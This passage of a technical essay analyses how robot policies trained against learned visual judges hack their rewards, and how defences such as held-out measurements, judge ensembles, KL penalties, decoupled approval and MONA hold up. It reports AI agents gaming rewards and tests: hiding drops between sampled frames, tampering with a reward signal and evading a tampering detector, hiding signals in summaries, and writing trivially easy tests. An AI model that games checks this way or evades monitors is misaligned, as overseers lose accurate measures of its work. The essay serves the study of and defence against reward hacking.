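Choosing the six middle frames independently would be worse than shifting them together. Each has a 95% chance of missing a particular half-second, so all six miss it with probability

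$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

because independent frames sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps.

With random timing, the trick still works 65% of the time. Using more frames reduces that figure but takes more computing. At ten frames per second, the gap between frames is a tenth of a second, roughly the time a cube takes to fall 5 cm from rest. Training could push the policy towards ever shorter drops, although the fingers also need time to open and close. Scoring only a random fifth of attempts at the full frame rate would take less computing. If the judge always catches the drop in those attempts, an arm that always drops the object gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52, so carrying the object without dropping it gets more reward once it succeeds more than about half the time.

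The judge must also be able to use the extra frames. Tan and colleagues shuffled the frames of recorded tasks, had judges estimate the progress shown in each frame, and correlated the estimates with the true order. Their larger multi-view model had an average correlation of 0.96 on a few key frames and 0.94 on densely sampled ones. GVL, an earlier method that uses a general-purpose model, fell from 0.20 to 0.13. Putting frames in order is easier than noticing a brief drop, and the most common error in SOLE-R1's failures was missing brief events.

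To detect exchanges of identical objects, the engineer can add a tracker, a program that labels each object and follows it through the video. The reward then depends on where the labelled cube ends up. But the tracker can swap labels when objects pass each other. If it does so in 5% of crossings, it will get through ten crossings without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A policy that gets more reward from these mistakes would learn to make more crossings. The engineer could also put a tag on the underside of each cube and read it after the attempt, which would identify the cubes even after a completely hidden exchange.

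Open-ended questions address side effects outside the judge's instruction, but they can also produce false alarms. Suppose a robot breaks something in 5% of attempts, and a judge reports 80% of breakages but raises a false alarm in 36% of the other attempts, the rate at which GPT-4o reported artificial objects in Shin's unaltered chest images. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.36} \approx 0.10$$

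If every alarm reduced the reward, most deductions would fall on clean attempts. The policy might also learn to break things out of the camera's view. The answers are probably more useful for deciding which videos a person should watch.

### A measurement kept out of training

To find out whether any of these defences works, an engineer needs a measurement that never affects the reward. In their drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record of joints and contacts. On a physical robot, the measurement could come from a scale under the bowl or a camera that the judge doesn't use. It doesn't prevent deception, but it can reveal any deception whose effects it records, because training never rewards the policy for distorting it. The drawback is that the engineer can't use this measurement to train the robot, even though it is a good source of information.

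If the measurement is added to the reward once hacking appears, the policy may learn to tamper with the measurement. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated agent that collected apples in a three-dimensional world. The world also contained the agent's reward signal, stored as the distance between two blocks. The agent could increase its reward by pushing the blocks, and with ordinary training it tampered in 78% of episodes.

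The researchers then trained a network to detect tampering. On a separately trained agent, the network caught every episode with tampering. But when they trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector was fairly sure, the agent learned to go back and forth between the blocks, moving each one slightly. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode.

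A second learned judge is a weaker check than a physical measurement, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated language models with a larger reward model. It had learned from the same data as the reward models used in training, so they added a differently trained model as another check. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared two held-out judges from different model families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so on the open-ended prompts an engineer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge was held out.

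### Several judges at once

An engineer can also use the lowest score from several judges (an ensemble) as the reward, so that a policy must fool all of them at once. Suppose each of five judges overrates a certain kind of failure 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it together in $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%, of cases. But if half of each judge's errors have a common cause, such as a camera angle that hides the gap, all five are wrong in at least 10% of cases, and adding more judges doesn't lower that figure.

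Some evidence suggests that ensembles help. In a small grid world, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) trained new policies from scratch on reward models that were already trained. With a single reward model, many of the new policies did far worse than the earlier policy that had helped produce the reward model's training data, and some earned almost nothing. With the combined reward of five models, all the new policies did at least as well as the earlier one.

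Eisenstein and colleagues found clearer limits with language models. For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained networks in five separate runs each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the outputs of a policy trained against one of them. Ensembles of five were more robust than single models, especially when the members came from different pretrained networks. Even so, policies still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the policy was rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when it was rewarded for overall quality. Using the ensemble's lowest score as the reward worked worse overall than using the mean, the median or the mean with a deduction for disagreement.

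Afrin and Shihab put a number on the effect of shared errors. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. In their tests, four language-model judges were worth about 1.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, and with that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/0.56$, or 1.8.

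They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge gives an attempt 0.3 too much, the scores look exactly as they would if the attempt were really 0.3 better. Disagreement between judges reflects only the errors they don't share. A policy that has found a shared blind spot will therefore produce high scores and little disagreement, which an engineer could easily mistake for success.

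The same work shows how the problem grows with the number of attempts. If the errors are normally distributed with variance $v$, the expected largest error among $K$ attempts is at most $\sqrt{2v \ln K}$. This bound is 2.6 standard deviations for 32 attempts and 4.1 for 5,040, so it grows slowly. But it assumes that the distribution of errors stays the same during the search. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards attempts with large errors, so the error can exceed the bound.

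For robots, this favours ensembles whose judges receive different evidence. Five judges that watch the same hover from the same camera share the most important blind spot, however differently their developers trained them. The lowest-score rule also rejects more honest successes than a single judge would. If five judges each independently reject 10% of honest successes, the ensemble rejects 41%.

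Tan and colleagues use a method that resembles an ensemble but takes less compute. Their judge estimates progress once from the starting image and once from an image of the goal, and the system gives less weight to updates when the two estimates disagree. This should catch unfamiliar scenes that confuse the model, but it won't catch a hover that looks like success in both comparisons.

### Distance from the initial policy

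A stronger penalty for moving away from the initial policy slows the growth of a rare trick. If the trick appears in one attempt in 1,000 and scores 0.5 higher than everything else, raising the penalty $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts its share of attempts after idealized training from 13% to 0.27%. The higher penalty holds back a genuine skill just as much if it starts out equally rare and earns the same extra score.

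The penalty depends on how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the change is good. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, training on Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures, but the resulting policies ended about as far from the initial policy as those trained on rewards that didn't increase these failures. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward model, and that engineers want the policy to move away from its starting point when the improvement is real.

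With a fixed reference policy, the penalty does set a ceiling on how common the trick becomes. Engineers who continue training from the latest policy remove that ceiling. After $n$ rounds, each measured against the policy from the round before, the odds of the trick have grown by

$$\left(e^{a/\beta}\right)^n = e^{na/\beta}$$

where $a$ is its advantage in score. This is the same as one round with the penalty divided by $n$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the trick from the example passes half of all attempts after seven rounds. Gentler optimization gives an engineer more time to notice a problem, which is useful only if somebody measures true success along the way.

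### Paying for progress

How the engineer turns progress scores into reward affects whether it pays to hold a successful-looking pose. It seems natural to pay for each increase in the judge's progress estimate $\Phi$. But when later rewards count for less, those payments add up to

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t(\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t) = -\Phi_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t$$

The last sum grows with every step the robot spends at high estimated progress, so the robot can collect reward by getting close to the goal and waiting there. Tan and colleagues avoid this by giving a reward of $\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$, as does Robo-Dopamine 2.0. On three physical tasks, average success was 85.0% with this form and 41.3% without it. Robots trained without it tended to stop in states that were good enough to score well.

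This removes the reward for waiting, but a policy can still earn reward with a convincing fake. The system also gives a bonus of 1 when the same judge estimates progress at 0.95 or higher, so a hover that reaches this threshold gets the full bonus.

### Approval separate from the outcome

A more radical change is to stop rewarding outcomes. Instead, a supervisor, human or automatic, rates each action by how useful it seems for the task, and the agent learns to maximize only the rating of its current action. Uesato and colleagues call this rating approval. An agent trained this way has no incentive to set up tampering that takes effect later, though it may still tamper when the effect is immediate.

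Their decoupled approval also removes the immediate incentive. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. Let $k$ be the rated action, $\delta(k)$ its rating and $c$ whatever the tampering adds to the rating. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \ln \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \ln \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(k)\big]$$

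where $\nabla \ln \pi(k)$ is the direction in which the network's weights must change to make $k$ more likely. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions must still add up to 1. Tampering raises the rating of whichever action the supervisor happens to be considering, so on average it doesn't reinforce the action that caused it.

| Training in the apple world | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
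|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing by tampering, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval reached the same rate. Most of the improvement came from approval, and decoupling accounted for the last 12 points. However, the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and a new robot task would have no such network to supervise it.

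The mathematics also holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, which a blocked camera might not do. If the last clear image showed a nearly finished task, a judge might rate "stay still" above "close the fingers". That would change the ranking of actions and could mislead training even with decoupling.

MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, applies a similar idea to tricks with several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step $i$, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

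$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's prediction of how much the action will help later. The update does not use rewards from later steps. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer considers each step useful at the time.

In the drop behind a box, MONA would stop the high score at the end from reinforcing the earlier opening of the fingers. Opening them halfway through the lift would earn approval only if the overseer thought it helped to lift the cube. In the loan experiment, a model trained with MONA no longer revealed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In another experiment, where a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on independent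 tests.

A visual judge's approval must not depend on what the action later produces. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model reached from each summary, the hidden signals returned. A judge that scores an action from images recorded afterward has a similar flaw if the action can affect those images. To avoid this, the judge would have to score the proposed movement from the image recorded before it, which is probably harder than recognizing a finished task.

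MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, so a gripper could still learn to hover in front of the cube if the judge approved of that movement. The engineer also has to choose the length of a step. If one step covers the whole lift, the drop happens within that step and MONA doesn't prevent it. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the overseer must rate a hundred movements for every ten seconds of motion. Training with MONA can also miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, where they consider ordinary monitoring sufficient.

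### Whether a defence removes a deception or moves it

Researchers who distrust such defences expect each one to lead the policy to another weakness. Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. The best evidence for this view is the tampering detector, which worked perfectly until an agent trained against it.

Other results suggest that some defences eliminate a kind of deception. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level that would occur by accident, without detecting any of it. A second view also broke up the Stanford students' line of misleading positions.

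The difference seems to depend on what the defence changes. The detector left the reward for tampering in place and penalized only the tampering it recognized, so training favoured a version it missed. Decoupled approval removed that reward, and the second view made the misleading positions look wrong. A policy can't get around either by doing the same thing more subtly. On this reasoning, a second camera, a weight reading or a full frame rate should keep working longer than a penalty for suspicious-looking behaviour, as long as the evidence they add can't be easily faked.

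A defence can also help by making the next trick harder to find. Hiding a drop from two cameras and a force sensor may take several well-timed movements that a policy rarely finds by chance. More capable policies and longer training weaken that protection. Averaging the scores also weakens it, because it rewards the policy for each camera it fools, even before it has learned the full trick.

Neither *MVR* nor *Robo-Dopamine* settles this for robots. A direct test would train policies on the judge's score alone, first with one camera and then with several, and use a held-out measurement to sort the remaining failures by type. If the total falls, the extra cameras have prevented some failures, but if hidden drops replace misaligned grippers one for one, the cameras have only changed the type of failure.
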